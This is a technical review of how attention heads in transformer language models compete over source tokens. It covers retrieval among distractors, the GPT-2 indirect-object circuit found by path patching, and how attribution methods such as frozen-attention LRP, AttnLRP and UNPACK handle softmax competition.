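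This condition is necessary but far from sufficient, because the proof leaves out the other distractors. Suppose $N = 10{,}000$, $\sigma = 1$, $\rho = 0.5$, $a_0 = 0$ and the evidence score is 4.3. The bound is consistent with an accuracy of 92%, but the evidence's weight is only about 0.004. That is far below the threshold, so under the theorem's own assumptions the model would almost always be wrong. Reaching the threshold takes an evidence score of about $\log N$.

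Ghaffari and colleagues tested the predicted decline on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. They hid a fact among 100 to 1,000 sentences from a novel, along with decoys that had the same phrasing but different values. The model answered all ten trials correctly with 100 sentences and eight of ten at each of 300, 500 and 1,000. Every wrong answer was one of the decoys, as competition would predict. But even if length had no effect on the error rate, all six errors would fall in the three longer conditions about 15% of the time. Accuracy also stayed at 80% from 300 sentences to 1,000, while the theory predicts that it keeps falling towards chance.

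Ghaffari and colleagues also examined attention inside two smaller models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B, using 20, 50 and 100 distractor sentences. For each head they added up the weight on each sentence, took the logarithm and standardized the results. In Llama the largest distractor score averaged 2.29, 2.63 and 2.96 standard units, close to the 2.45, 2.80 and 3.04 given by $\sqrt{2\log N}$. In Gemma it averaged 2.31, 4.18 and 3.02. They take this as support for the predicted scale, but $\sqrt{2\log N}$ is a poor approximation for so few distractors. The expected maximum of 20, 50 or 100 normal variables is 1.87, 2.25 or 2.51, and the averages for both models are higher in every case. The models' scores have heavier tails than a normal distribution, so extreme distractor scores are more common than the theorem assumes.

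Gemma still retrieved the fact in all 30 of these trials, and it also made no errors with up to 400 sentences of generic filler. Its accuracy fell sharply only when the distractors closely copied the wording of the evidence. Ghaffari and colleagues therefore interpret $N$ as an effective number of distractors, counting only those that score near the evidence.

### From one head to a whole model

The formulas above support this reading. Suppose that among 128,000 source tokens, 100 score 6 below the evidence and all the others score 15 below it. If the evidence contributes 1 to the denominator, the 100 strong competitors add 0.25 in total and the remaining 127,900 tokens add only 0.04, so the evidence keeps 0.78 of the weight. A head that scores ordinary text this far below the evidence gains little from a shorter context, but would gain much more from removing the 100 strong competitors.

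Scores can depend on a token's position as well as its content, so a head can also reduce competition by giving low scores to all tokens outside a certain range, whatever their content. Some models build in a hard limit. Many of Gemma 3's layers use a sliding window in which heads attend only to nearby tokens, so the number of competitors stops growing once the text fills the window. The evidence must then be in the window, or other layers must carry its information there.

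Several heads can also cover different important tokens, so a limit on each head does not apply unchanged to the whole layer. Mudarisov and colleagues calculate that if each head covers a fraction $p$ of the important tokens, $H$ independent heads cover $1-(1-p)^H$ of them, or 99% for three heads at $p = 0.8$. Heads that learned from the same data and read the same residual stream are unlikely to be independent, so the true gain is probably smaller.

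Training can also widen the margin, but it creates little pressure to widen it beyond what the training texts require. The training signal fades once the evidence has nearly all of a head's weight, because a higher score then barely changes that weight. Long-range training examples are also scarce. Mohsin and colleagues report that in SlimPajama, a large collection of web text, fewer than 20% of training pairs in a 2,048-token window span more than half the window. A model's margin can therefore be ample at the lengths it trained on but too small at longer ones.

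It is also unclear how much weight the evidence needs. Bansal and colleagues define successful retrieval as a weight above a threshold, and the accuracy bound for context poisoning also assumes a threshold. But evidence with a small weight can still have a readable effect on the head's output. Suppose the $N$ competitors have equal scores, and their values are independent random vectors that average to zero and have the same length as the evidence's value. Their contributions mostly cancel, leaving a remainder about $1/\sqrt{N}$ times the length of one value vector. At $N = 10{,}000$ and a margin of 5, the evidence contributes 0.015 and the remainder is about 0.010, so the evidence is still the larger part of the output. In this idealized case, that holds as long as the margin exceeds $\frac{1}{2}\log N$, half the margin needed for the evidence to match the competitors' combined weight. Values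 in real text are not independent, and the contributions of distractors that repeat the same wrong answer would add up instead of cancelling.

A model that reasons in writing before it answers gets more chances to attend to the evidence, because each token it generates produces new queries. Bansal and colleagues prove that one attention step at a generated token can pass on the evidence's value only in proportion to the weight it gives the evidence. Extra tokens therefore don't help if they all attend to the evidence weakly, but a single query that matches it well can recover it for later tokens. In their experiments, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters looked for a one-line bug in up to 10,000 lines of code. Written reasoning improved accuracy on short stretches of code, but the benefit nearly vanished on long ones. Either weak attention to the bug or a growing difficulty in recognizing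 it as an error would explain this, and accuracy alone is not enough to tell which.

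## Circuit experiments: how GPT-2 suppresses the wrong name

The formulas so far take a head's scores as given, but in a trained model earlier heads help set them. The best-studied example is in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, where a few heads shift later heads' attention from one name in a sentence to another.

### The task and the circuit

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". One way to solve it is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

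Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, picks the right name. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names. A logit is the number a model gives each possible next token before a final softmax turns them into probabilities, so the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the two names. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56 in favour of the right name, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

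That percentage compares only the two names. The right name's mean probability was 49%, so much of the remaining probability went to other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on a different set of such sentences, and stricter scoring may explain part of the gap.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that carries out a task. Wang and colleagues found one with 26 attention heads in seven classes. Three steps do most of the work in the example sentence:

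1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write into the residual stream that the name is a repeat and where it occurred before. Induction heads, which normally help a model to continue a repeated sequence, supply the same kind of information.
2. At the last token, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" with a mean weight of 0.51. They copy this information to the last position.
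3. Three name-mover heads, also at "to", compute their queries from the result. They attend to "Mary" with a mean weight of 0.59 and copy her name to the output.

The S-inhibition heads barely need to attend to the first "John", because the second one already contains information about its position. The name movers generally copy whichever name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues calculated what a name mover would output if all its weight were on a given name, that name was among its top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The name that a name mover promotes therefore depends mainly on its attention weights.

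### Path patching

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to find these connections. It measures how much one component (the sender) affects the model's output through its direct effect on another (the receiver). For example, the sender can be an S-inhibition head and the receiver can be the name movers' queries.

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a copy in which three unrelated names replace the original ones, and store the activations from both. The copy has the same grammar but no repeated name.
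2. Run the original sentence again with the sender's output taken from the copy. Keep the outputs of all other heads at their original values, but recompute the multi-layer perceptrons and the normalization steps.
3. Record the queries that the name movers would compute in this run. They differ from the original queries only because of the direct path from the sender.
4. Run the original sentence once more with the recorded queries, let everything after them respond normally, and measure the logit difference.

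A large average drop over more than 200 sentence pairs means the path carries information the model needs for the task. The method freezes other heads in step 2, but in step 4 each name mover recomputes its softmax with the new query, so the result includes competition between source tokens. An attribution with frozen attention leaves this competition out.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. The name-mover heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) raised the logit difference most directly. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had a large effect through the name movers' queries. By path patching into the values of these four heads, they found the duplicate-token and induction heads.

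The name movers normally attend mainly to "Mary", but their attention shifted to the first "John" when Wang and colleagues patched the paths from all four S-inhibition heads at once. The patch changes only the queries, so the keys and values of the two names stay the same. The attention weights change because the new queries match those keys differently.

### Two signals

The S-inhibition heads could make the name movers attend less to the name "John" wherever it occurs (a token signal), or to a particular position whatever name is there (a position signal). Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. For instance, swapping the first two names reverses the position signal and keeps the token signal. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

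| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone gives "John" a higher logit than "Mary", while reversing the token signal alone only halves the logit difference. When both are reversed, the name movers attend to "John" and copy his name almost as strongly as they normally copy Mary's. The two effects roughly add. If an original signal counts as +1, a reversed one as −1 and an unrelated token signal as 0, the logit difference is about 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the token signal.

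The duplicate-token and induction heads supply the position signal. Patching in their outputs from sentences with altered positions produced at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching in outputs from sentences that changed the repeated name but not its position produced less than 8%.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the signal encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John". Adding text before the sentence hardly changed the result, which rules out a signal based on absolute position. Researchers later examined the signal more closely with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few features, many of them interpretable. The three features that mattered most, all in layer 5, tracked whether the repeated name had come before or after the word "and".

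A test without the autoencoders supports this. The researchers replaced the names, added filler at the start and put more filler between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". They then took the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" from these altered sentences and inserted them into runs on the original sentences. About 93% of the logit difference remained, measured against setting those outputs to zero. When they instead changed only "and" to "alongside", about 43% remained. The position signal therefore largely reflects where the name falls relative to "and", which appears between the names in this kind of sentence.

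### Did John's score fall or Mary's rise?

S-inhibition heads could produce a preference for Mary by lowering John's score, as their name suggests, or by raising Mary's, which would reduce John's weight through the softmax denominator. Suppose that, without the signal from these heads, a name mover gives each name a weight of 0.30 and all other tokens together 0.40, and that the signal then gives Mary's score a margin of 2 over John's.

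| | Mary | John | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the signal | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| John's score falls by 2 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Mary's score rises by 2 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

In both cases, the token "Mary" ends up with 7.4 times the weight of "John". Lowering the score of "John" shifts more of its lost weight to the rest of the sentence than to "Mary", while raising the score of "Mary" takes weight from every other token.

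A new query can change the other tokens' scores as well as Mary's. Lowering every score except Mary's by 2 gives the same weights as raising hers by 2, so the other tokens' weights can't show which change occurred.

Even the raw scores can mislead. GPT-2's key biases add the same amount to every source token's score, which doesn't affect the attention weights, but this amount changes when the S-inhibition heads change the query. It is safer to measure how each name's score changes relative to the other tokens' scores.

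The sparse-autoencoder researchers calculated how much the path from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to name mover 9.9 added to the score of the second name in the sentence. The path lowered that score when the second name was the wrong one, like John in the example, and raised it when the second name was the right one, like Mary in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variation in this contribution over 100 sentences. The calculation covers only one path and one name position, and it does not establish how much inhibiting the wrong name or boosting the right one matters for the final weights.

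In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) split the matrix that a head uses to compare queries and keys into 64 independent parts, and found that a few of them usually account for a high attention score. When they kept only those parts, head 8.6 stood out among the earlier heads that contribute to the queries of name movers 9.9 and 10.0. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 were also prominent for 9.9. Removing one of these contributions usually lowered the logit difference, and doubling one usually raised it, although the change to the residual stream was tiny.

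The paper's tracing starts only from source tokens that get more than half of a head's attention weight. For a name mover, that token is normally Mary, so the traces give little information about what happens to John's score. A token's weight also depends on the other tokens' scores, so its own score cannot explain the weight by itself. In one of the paper's examples, head 8.6 gave a token a score of 28.1, which is 3.5 after division by $\sqrt{64}$, and a weight of about 0.83. The exponential of 3.5 is about 33, so the exponentials of all the other tokens' scaled scores must sum to about 7. If they summed to 100, the same score would give a weight of only 0.25.

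In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) studied the margin between the name movers' scores for the two names, which avoided the question of which score moves. They calculated the direction in the 768-dimensional residual stream after layer 8 that changes this margin most quickly. They then swapped the component along that direction between sentences that differ only in the order of the names. On average, this reduced the logit difference by 111.5%, slightly reversing it, and the model chose the wrong name in 45.1% of cases. The choice between the two names depends on the margin, and this experiment is good evidence that the model controls the margin largely through a single direction.

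### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov and colleagues also looked for such directions with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping the component along it changes the model's answer as much as possible. In the residual stream after layer 8, this method found a direction similar to the one calculated from the scores. Swapping the component along the trained direction reduced the logit difference by 140.7% and changed the answer in 74.8% of cases.

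The search also found a direction inside the multi-layer perceptron of layer 8, which plays no significant part in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. Swapping along this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but swapping the perceptron's whole activation slightly increased it. The perceptron's output matrix maps at least three quarters of the activation's dimensions to zero. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the matrix maps to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They call this an interpretability illusion, because the swap seems to locate a signal in the perceptron that doesn't normally pass through it.

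A three-unit network shows how this can happen. For an input $x$, the units hold $x$, 0 and $x$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals $x$. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries the signal. Suppose we replace the component along the diagonal between the first two units with its value from a run on input $x'$. The second unit becomes $(x'-x)/2$ and the output becomes $x'$, the same output we would get by replacing the third unit.

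In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the label "illusion". They argue that real representations will usually have parts that later layers ignore, so having such a part doesn't make a direction illusory. In the three-unit network, they apply the same test to the third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Only 20% of the effect remains after they remove the ignored part of its direction.

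That figure depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction shorter than unit length. Rescaling it, as the code of Makelov and colleagues does, restores the full effect, although Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger. The remaining part points along (0, 2, 1), and a swap along the unit vector in that direction changes the output to exactly $x'$. But the illusory diagonal leaves a remainder in the same direction, so it passes the rescaled test too. The test cannot distinguish the two directions in a network this simple, with a single output, so the counterexample neither refutes the test nor supports it.

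The other disagreement is about what counts as success. The perceptron direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a signal, so a single component that moves the log-odds halfway is significant. The case against the perceptron direction is still strong, because replacing the whole activation does not reproduce its effect. The direction in the residual stream passes the same kind of check, since it still reduced the logit difference by 127.5% after the researchers removed the part that the name movers' queries ignore. The dispute therefore does not weaken the evidence that the S-inhibition heads control the margin between the names.

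### Heads that write against a name

Two more heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10, also inhibit a name, but they do it through their output-value circuits. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers. Like the name movers, they attend to names, but their output lowers the logit of the name they attend to. In the example, they mostly lower the logit of "Mary", the right answer. A negative name mover can give "Mary" a large attention weight and still make it less likely as the next word, so its attention weights alone don't show whether it raises or lowers a name's logit.

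*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains why a model might have such heads. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict a repeat of "love". Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, the head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions across ordinary web text.

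These heads complicate experiments that remove components. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight backup heads took over much of the copying. The negative heads also stopped suppressing "Mary", because the model no longer strongly predicted that name before they acted. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to the two negative heads. A small drop after a knockout is therefore weak evidence that a head was unimportant.

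### The same heads on another task

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found the same kinds of heads in the larger GPT-2 medium. Three inhibition heads write into the queries of a larger group of mover heads. The model's one negative mover head is more useful than those in GPT-2 small, because it attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit of the wrong name.

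They then tried a task with no names. The text lists three coloured objects, for example a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. After one solved example, GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours in the question, but was right only 49.6% of the time. Of the 32 most important heads for this task, 25 were also among the most important for the names task. The mover heads were largely the same, but their queries depended on heads that gather information about which object the question concerns. The inhibition heads attended to all the colours without favouring the wrong ones, so they did little to help the model choose the right one.

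Merullo and colleagues therefore forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover head to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours.

| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention uses the right answer to choose where the heads attend, so it leaves open whether the model could have solved the task this way by itself. But it shows that the later heads respond to an inhibition signal about colours much as they do to one about names.

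The accuracies alone don't show that competition for attention is responsible, because the negative mover head, which writes directly against the wrong colours, produces nearly as large a gain as the inhibition heads. The mover heads' attention is stronger evidence. On average, their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7%, while their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. If both figures are shares of a head's total weight, about two thirds of the lost weight went to tokens other than the right colour. The softmax produces this pattern when the scores of the wrong colours fall. If only the score of the right colour had risen, the other tokens would have lost weight too. Averages over several heads can hide a mixture of both changes, and Merullo and colleagues did not report the scores.

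### Altered sentences and the limits of the design

If the model detects the wrong name by its repetition, repeating the right name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by putting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that both names occur twice. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases. In control passages, where the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the logit difference was 3.64 and the model preferred the wrong name in 0.4% of cases. Merely adding a sentence therefore does not explain the increase in errors.

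The S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary" in these passages, which could cause errors in two ways. The heads could copy a signal against "Mary", or "Mary" could take attention weight from the second "John" and weaken the signal against "John". In the second case, competition among source tokens in the S-inhibition heads would reduce their influence over competition in the next set of heads. The error rate alone does not show which explanation is correct.

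The result also shows that the simple rule is incomplete. Discarding every repeated name would leave no name to choose, but the model still preferred the right one in more than three quarters of cases. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposes a harder test in which "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice, so a circuit that suppresses the most repeated name should answer "John".

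Parts of the original circuit also remain unexplained. Its 26 heads reproduce 87% of the full model's logit difference when everything else in the attention layers is replaced by averages. But a search for weaknesses found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 in logit difference. Wang and colleagues also did not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or what the multi-layer perceptrons contribute, although the model fails at the task without the perceptrons after the first layer.

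The experiments give strong causal evidence that some heads control how others divide their attention between two candidates, but they cover only two small models and mostly use one family of short templates. Averaging over those templates can hide differences between sentences, such as those caused by the order of the names here, and ACC++, a later tracing method, finds circuits that vary with the prompt. The sentences are also only about 20 tokens long, and the only strong competitor is the wrong name, which the model can identify because it is repeated. In a long document, the relevant tokens may compete with thousands of others that lack such a cue.

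## Attributions that hold the attention weights fixed

Path patching can show that one head affects another, but each test needs a matched sentence and several runs of the model. Attribution methods instead divide credit for a single prediction among the source tokens, often using one run. Most of them simplify the task by holding the attention weights fixed, which removes the softmax from the calculation.

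### What freezing makes exact

Elhage and colleagues explain frozen attention as running a model twice. The first run records every head's attention weights, and the second uses the recorded weights instead of computing new ones. In their simplified models, which have only attention layers and no normalization, this makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens, so each logit is an exact sum of contributions from individual tokens. Within one head, those contributions are the naive terms $a_j v_j$.

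The split shows what each head carried from each token, given where the head attended. A researcher who wants to know which word a model copied can read the answer from the naive terms, without approximation. The method also doesn't require a second sentence for comparison or a separate run for each token.

The naive terms still differ from the exclusion effects, and freezing the attention weights also leaves out some connections between heads. An earlier head can change the values, keys or queries that a later head computes. Changes to the keys and queries act through the attention weights, so an attribution with frozen weights includes only the path through the values. In GPT-2's names circuit, the S-inhibition heads work mainly through the name movers' queries, and such an attribution omits that path.

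### Scoring the frozen terms

Direct logit attribution measures how much a component's output raises a particular logit. To apply it to source tokens, multiply each token's value by the head's output matrix and its attention weight, then take the dot product with the direction $d$ that raises the target logit:

$$a_j\,(W_O v_j)\cdot d$$

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) subtracts the average direction over the whole vocabulary from $d$, because raising every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. It also treats as constant the scaling in LayerNorm, which normalizes the residual stream before each layer. The result covers only the head's direct contribution to the logit and omits its effects through later layers.

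*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes norm-based analysis, which scores each source token by the length of the vector $a_j W_O v_j$ instead. A sink with a large weight and a tiny value therefore gets a low score. However, lengths have no sign, so a token that moves the output toward the wrong answer scores as highly as one that moves it just as far toward the right answer.

*Information Flow Routes* (2024) traces contributions back through the whole model. At each step it compares a term $z$ with the sum $y$ to which the term belongs, and gives the term a score of

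$$\max(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z-y\rVert_1,\ 0)$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. A term gets credit only if it is closer to the sum than zero is. The score doesn't depend on which output token the researcher wants to explain. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used the method alongside path patching, notes that it needs no matched sentences but tends to find larger circuits with more generic components.

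The earlier example with a sink, the evidence and a distractor shows how the scores differ. Each value is a single number, and the head's output is 0.2.

| Token | Attention weight | Logit attribution | Norm | Information flow | Exclusion effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.300 |
| Evidence | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.343 |
| Distractor | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.133 |

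All three methods give the sink zero, which correctly describes what the head moved. None of them shows that the output would rise to 0.5 without the sink. A token whose score an earlier head has lowered is equally hard to detect, because its naive term is small.

Using the values corrects an error in attributions based on weights alone. When Chen and colleagues divided credit within heads by attention weight, GPT-2 small's start token ranked as the most important token in 16 of 50 sentences from the names task. When they also accounted for what each token added to the output, the start token never ranked first.

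### Relevance propagation around the softmax and through it

Layer-wise relevance propagation assigns credit for the logit by distributing it backwards, one layer at a time. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the method's guiding principle, conservation, as requiring the contributions in every layer to sum to the predicted logit.

A simpler method, Gradient×Input, multiplies each input number by the gradient of the output with respect to it. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show that this breaks conservation in attention heads. The path through the values contributes the head's output $o$, as it should. The path through the scores adds

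$$\sum_k s_k\,a_k(v_k-o)$$

which is the covariance between scores and values under the attention weights. Each score is a product of a query and a key, so Gradient×Input counts this amount twice, once for each factor. In the three-token example, scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 produce the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The covariance is then about 0.05, and the credits sum to 0.30 although the output is only 0.2.

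Ali and colleagues restore conservation by treating the attention weights as constants. For a single head, their rule divides the credit in proportion to the naive terms. The query position gets no credit for where the head attended. Implementing the rule means stopping the gradient at the attention weights.

AttnLRP, a 2024 method, sends credit through the softmax instead. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, write out its rules and compare it with the frozen version, which they call CP-LRP. AttnLRP gives half of a head's credit to the values and half to the attention weights, then passes the second half back to the scores. In the three-token example, the credit at score $k$ is

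$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,s_k\,a_k(v_k-o)$$

or half the score times the score gradient. The sink gets −0.11, so this attribution can register that a token hurt by drawing weight away. The evidence gets 0.13 and the distractor 0.

But the rule multiplies by the score itself, so adding the same constant to every score changes the credits, even though it has no effect on the head. Subtracting 1.79 from all three scores changes the sink's credit to 0, the evidence's to −0.08 and the distractor's to 0.11. Sending credit through the softmax therefore doesn't guarantee a sensible measure of competition.

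The equal split between weights and values is also a convention, and You and colleagues show that similar splits depend on how a calculation is written. For example, if the credit for 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 is split equally at each multiplication, the three factors get 6, 6 and 12 when the first two are multiplied first, but 12, 6 and 6 when the last two are. In small attention models without a softmax, two equivalent orders of multiplication produced AttnLRP scores with a correlation of only 0.79. This direct test is not possible in ordinary attention, because the softmax comes between the two multiplications.

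### The frozen step in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs extend the idea from tokens to the features that sparse autoencoders and related networks find. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built an early version for GPT-2 small in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They replaced each multi-layer perceptron with a transcoder, which predicts the perceptron's output using only a few active features. With the attention weights fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is linear, and the credits of the graph's starting nodes sum exactly to the activation being studied.

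One example is a sentence that mentions "WebM" twice. At the second "Web", GPT-2 predicts "M", and a feature that promotes single capital letters is active. Tracing that feature back with frozen attention leads to the first "M". One feature there supplies 35% of the activation, and seven others supply another 33%. The trace correctly identifies what the model copied, but does not explain why the head attended to that "M".

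Ge and colleagues explain the attention score in a separate step by dividing it among pairs of features. The pairs that contribute most match a "Web" feature at the query position with features at the first "M" that mark the preceding token as "Web". The second "Web" therefore helps produce the answer by directing attention, a role that an attribution of the copied content can't show when it holds the attention weights fixed. Even the separate step explains only the score of "M", not its weight.

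Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs freeze attention weights in the same way for larger models. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues write in *Progress on Attention* that each edge in the original graphs sums the effects of every path through the attention heads between two features. The graph therefore shows that information moved between two positions, but not which head moved it. Adding features for the attention layers' outputs helps locate the movement but does not explain the attention weights.

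Jermyn and colleagues argue that this omission matters in cases such as multiple-choice questions, where the model has to attend to one of the answers and all the interesting logic is in that choice. A graph with frozen attention can trace the output back to the chosen answer but leave out the comparison that selected it. For this reason, Kamath and colleagues later added query-key attributions to the graphs.

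### Giving credit to queries and keys

Chen and colleagues introduce UNPACK, a method meant to credit the causes of attention while keeping the convenience of frozen weights. It works backwards from the target logit, taking two steps at each head.

1. It divides the head's credit among the source tokens according to what each one added to the output at the recorded attention weights.
2. It splits each token's share into three equal parts, one each for the query, the key and the value. Each part then goes to the earlier components that produced that vector.

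UNPACK can credit a head that helped direct attention even if none of that head's content reached the output. It runs the model once and needs no gradients or comparison sentence. When positive and negative terms nearly cancel, dividing by their sum would greatly inflate the credits, so UNPACK keeps the size of the denominator at 80% or more of the sum of the terms' absolute values. Without this safeguard, the token rankings were no better than chance in a test on 15 short prompts.

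The gain is clearest on the names task in GPT-2 small, where path patching had already established how the heads connect. Over 100 sentences, the best S-inhibition head found by UNPACK had a median rank of 1 among the heads feeding the name movers' queries, and at least one appeared in every trace. Among the heads feeding the keys, the best had a median rank of 10, and at least one appeared in 48% of the traces. The method recovers the path that freezing the attention weights normally hides, and identifies it as a path through the queries.

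These rankings leave out the heads in the first layer, which would otherwise take many of the top places. When Chen and colleagues replaced the repeated name with a third one, which removed the task, the first-layer heads kept their credit. Heads from the known circuit appeared much less often, with a drop of 30 to 70 percentage points for those in layers 2 to 6. This comparison was needed to separate the heads that serve the task from those that contribute to every sentence. UNPACK can compute credits from one sentence, but here that wasn't enough to tell which credits reflected causes.

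Another test concerns the second "John", the token that leads the model to suppress that name. Chen and colleagues measured the percentage of all positive credit that this token gets for predicting "John" over "Mary". For comparison, they measured the percentage that the third name gets in sentences with three different names, both for predicting itself and for predicting an unrelated name.

| Method | Third name, for itself | Third name, for an unrelated name | Second "John", for "John" |
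|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP (frozen) | 73.9 | 2.5 | 26.2 |
| AttnLRP | 54.5 | −4.3 | 2.1 |
| UNPACK | 23.9 | 8.7 | 7.3 |

Credit falls sharply even when the attention weights are held fixed. The fixed weights still reflect the result of competition, so a name that the name movers attend to less gets less credit for being copied. But CP-LRP still gives the second "John" substantial credit for supporting "John", whereas UNPACK gives it slightly less than an unrelated name gets in the same position. UNPACK's credit is negative in three of five models from Pythia, a family of open language models. Chen and colleagues caution that the comparison has no ground truth, so a larger fall in credit does not make a method better.

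UNPACK still leaves out competition within a head. It takes the attention weights as given when it divides credit among the source tokens, and a token with no weight gets no credit. If a distractor halves the weight of the evidence, no step attributes that loss to the distractor. The query and key steps also split raw scores among components, so a component that adds the same amount to every token's score can receive credit even though it cannot change any weight.

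Chen and colleagues avoid that last problem in a different measurement, of how strongly one component influences another. They use the standard deviation of a component's contribution across the source tokens, which ignores any common shift. This measure agrees well with the effect of removing the component's vector from the input to later attention layers. The within-layer rank correlation between the measure and the resulting damage to the model's predictions ranged from 0.72 to 0.86 across the five Pythia models.

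### Comparisons with removal

Evidence is mixed on whether attribution methods that propagate through the softmax predict the effects of removing source tokens better than methods that hold the attention weights fixed. Propagating through the softmax should give better predictions if accounting for competition is the main requirement for an attribution.

Ali and colleagues compared attributions with frozen and unfrozen attention weights on nine datasets, seven of them text. For text, they started with a sequence of placeholder tokens, restored the original words in order of relevance, and recorded how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. Freezing attention alone beat plain Gradient×Input on six datasets, tied on one and did worse on two. Freezing the scaling in LayerNorm helped much more, improving the score by 0.005 to 0.083. Freezing attention as well then improved all nine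 results, but by at most 0.015. The test never reduces the number of tokens competing for attention, because heads can still attend to the placeholders.

You and colleagues tested removal more directly. They used BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions, to classify the sentiment of film reviews from SST and IMDB. They masked one token at a time from attention, measured the change in the logit, and correlated these changes with the attributions. Chen and colleagues instead set the embeddings of more and more tokens to zero in GPT-2 small, on 300 passages of ordinary text. They compared removing the most relevant tokens first with removing the least relevant first. A larger gap between the two resulting curves means that the attributions rank the tokens better. You and colleagues also report such gaps.

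| Test | CP-LRP (frozen) | AttnLRP (through the softmax) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with single removals, BERT, SST | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Correlation with single removals, BERT, IMDB | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Gap between removal curves, BERT, SST | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Gap between removal curves, BERT, IMDB | 6.75 | 6.36 |
| Gap between removal curves, GPT-2 small | 0.049 | 0.066 |

The frozen method matches masking better than AttnLRP does on SST, which is surprising because masking lets the softmax redistribute weight. You et al. suspect that the cause is the linear approximation in AttnLRP's softmax rule, which can fail for a change as large as removing a token. Switching to frozen attention helped most in the middle and later layers. But the two methods also differ in how they divide credit between weights and values, so the comparison does not isolate the softmax rule. It is more cautious to conclude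 that a poor estimate of competition can be worse than none than to conclude that competition doesn't matter. A correlation of 0.52 also leaves roughly three quarters of the variation in removal effects unexplained.

The ranking reverses in GPT-2, but those tests also remove tokens in a different way and measure a different output. Small implementation choices can matter even more. Chen and colleagues found that AttnLRP ranked tokens usefully on 99% of passages when they used it to explain the target logit relative to the average logit, but on only 6% when they used it to explain the raw logit. GPT-2's raw logits are around −100, so a method that conserves credit also has to account for that arbitrary offset.

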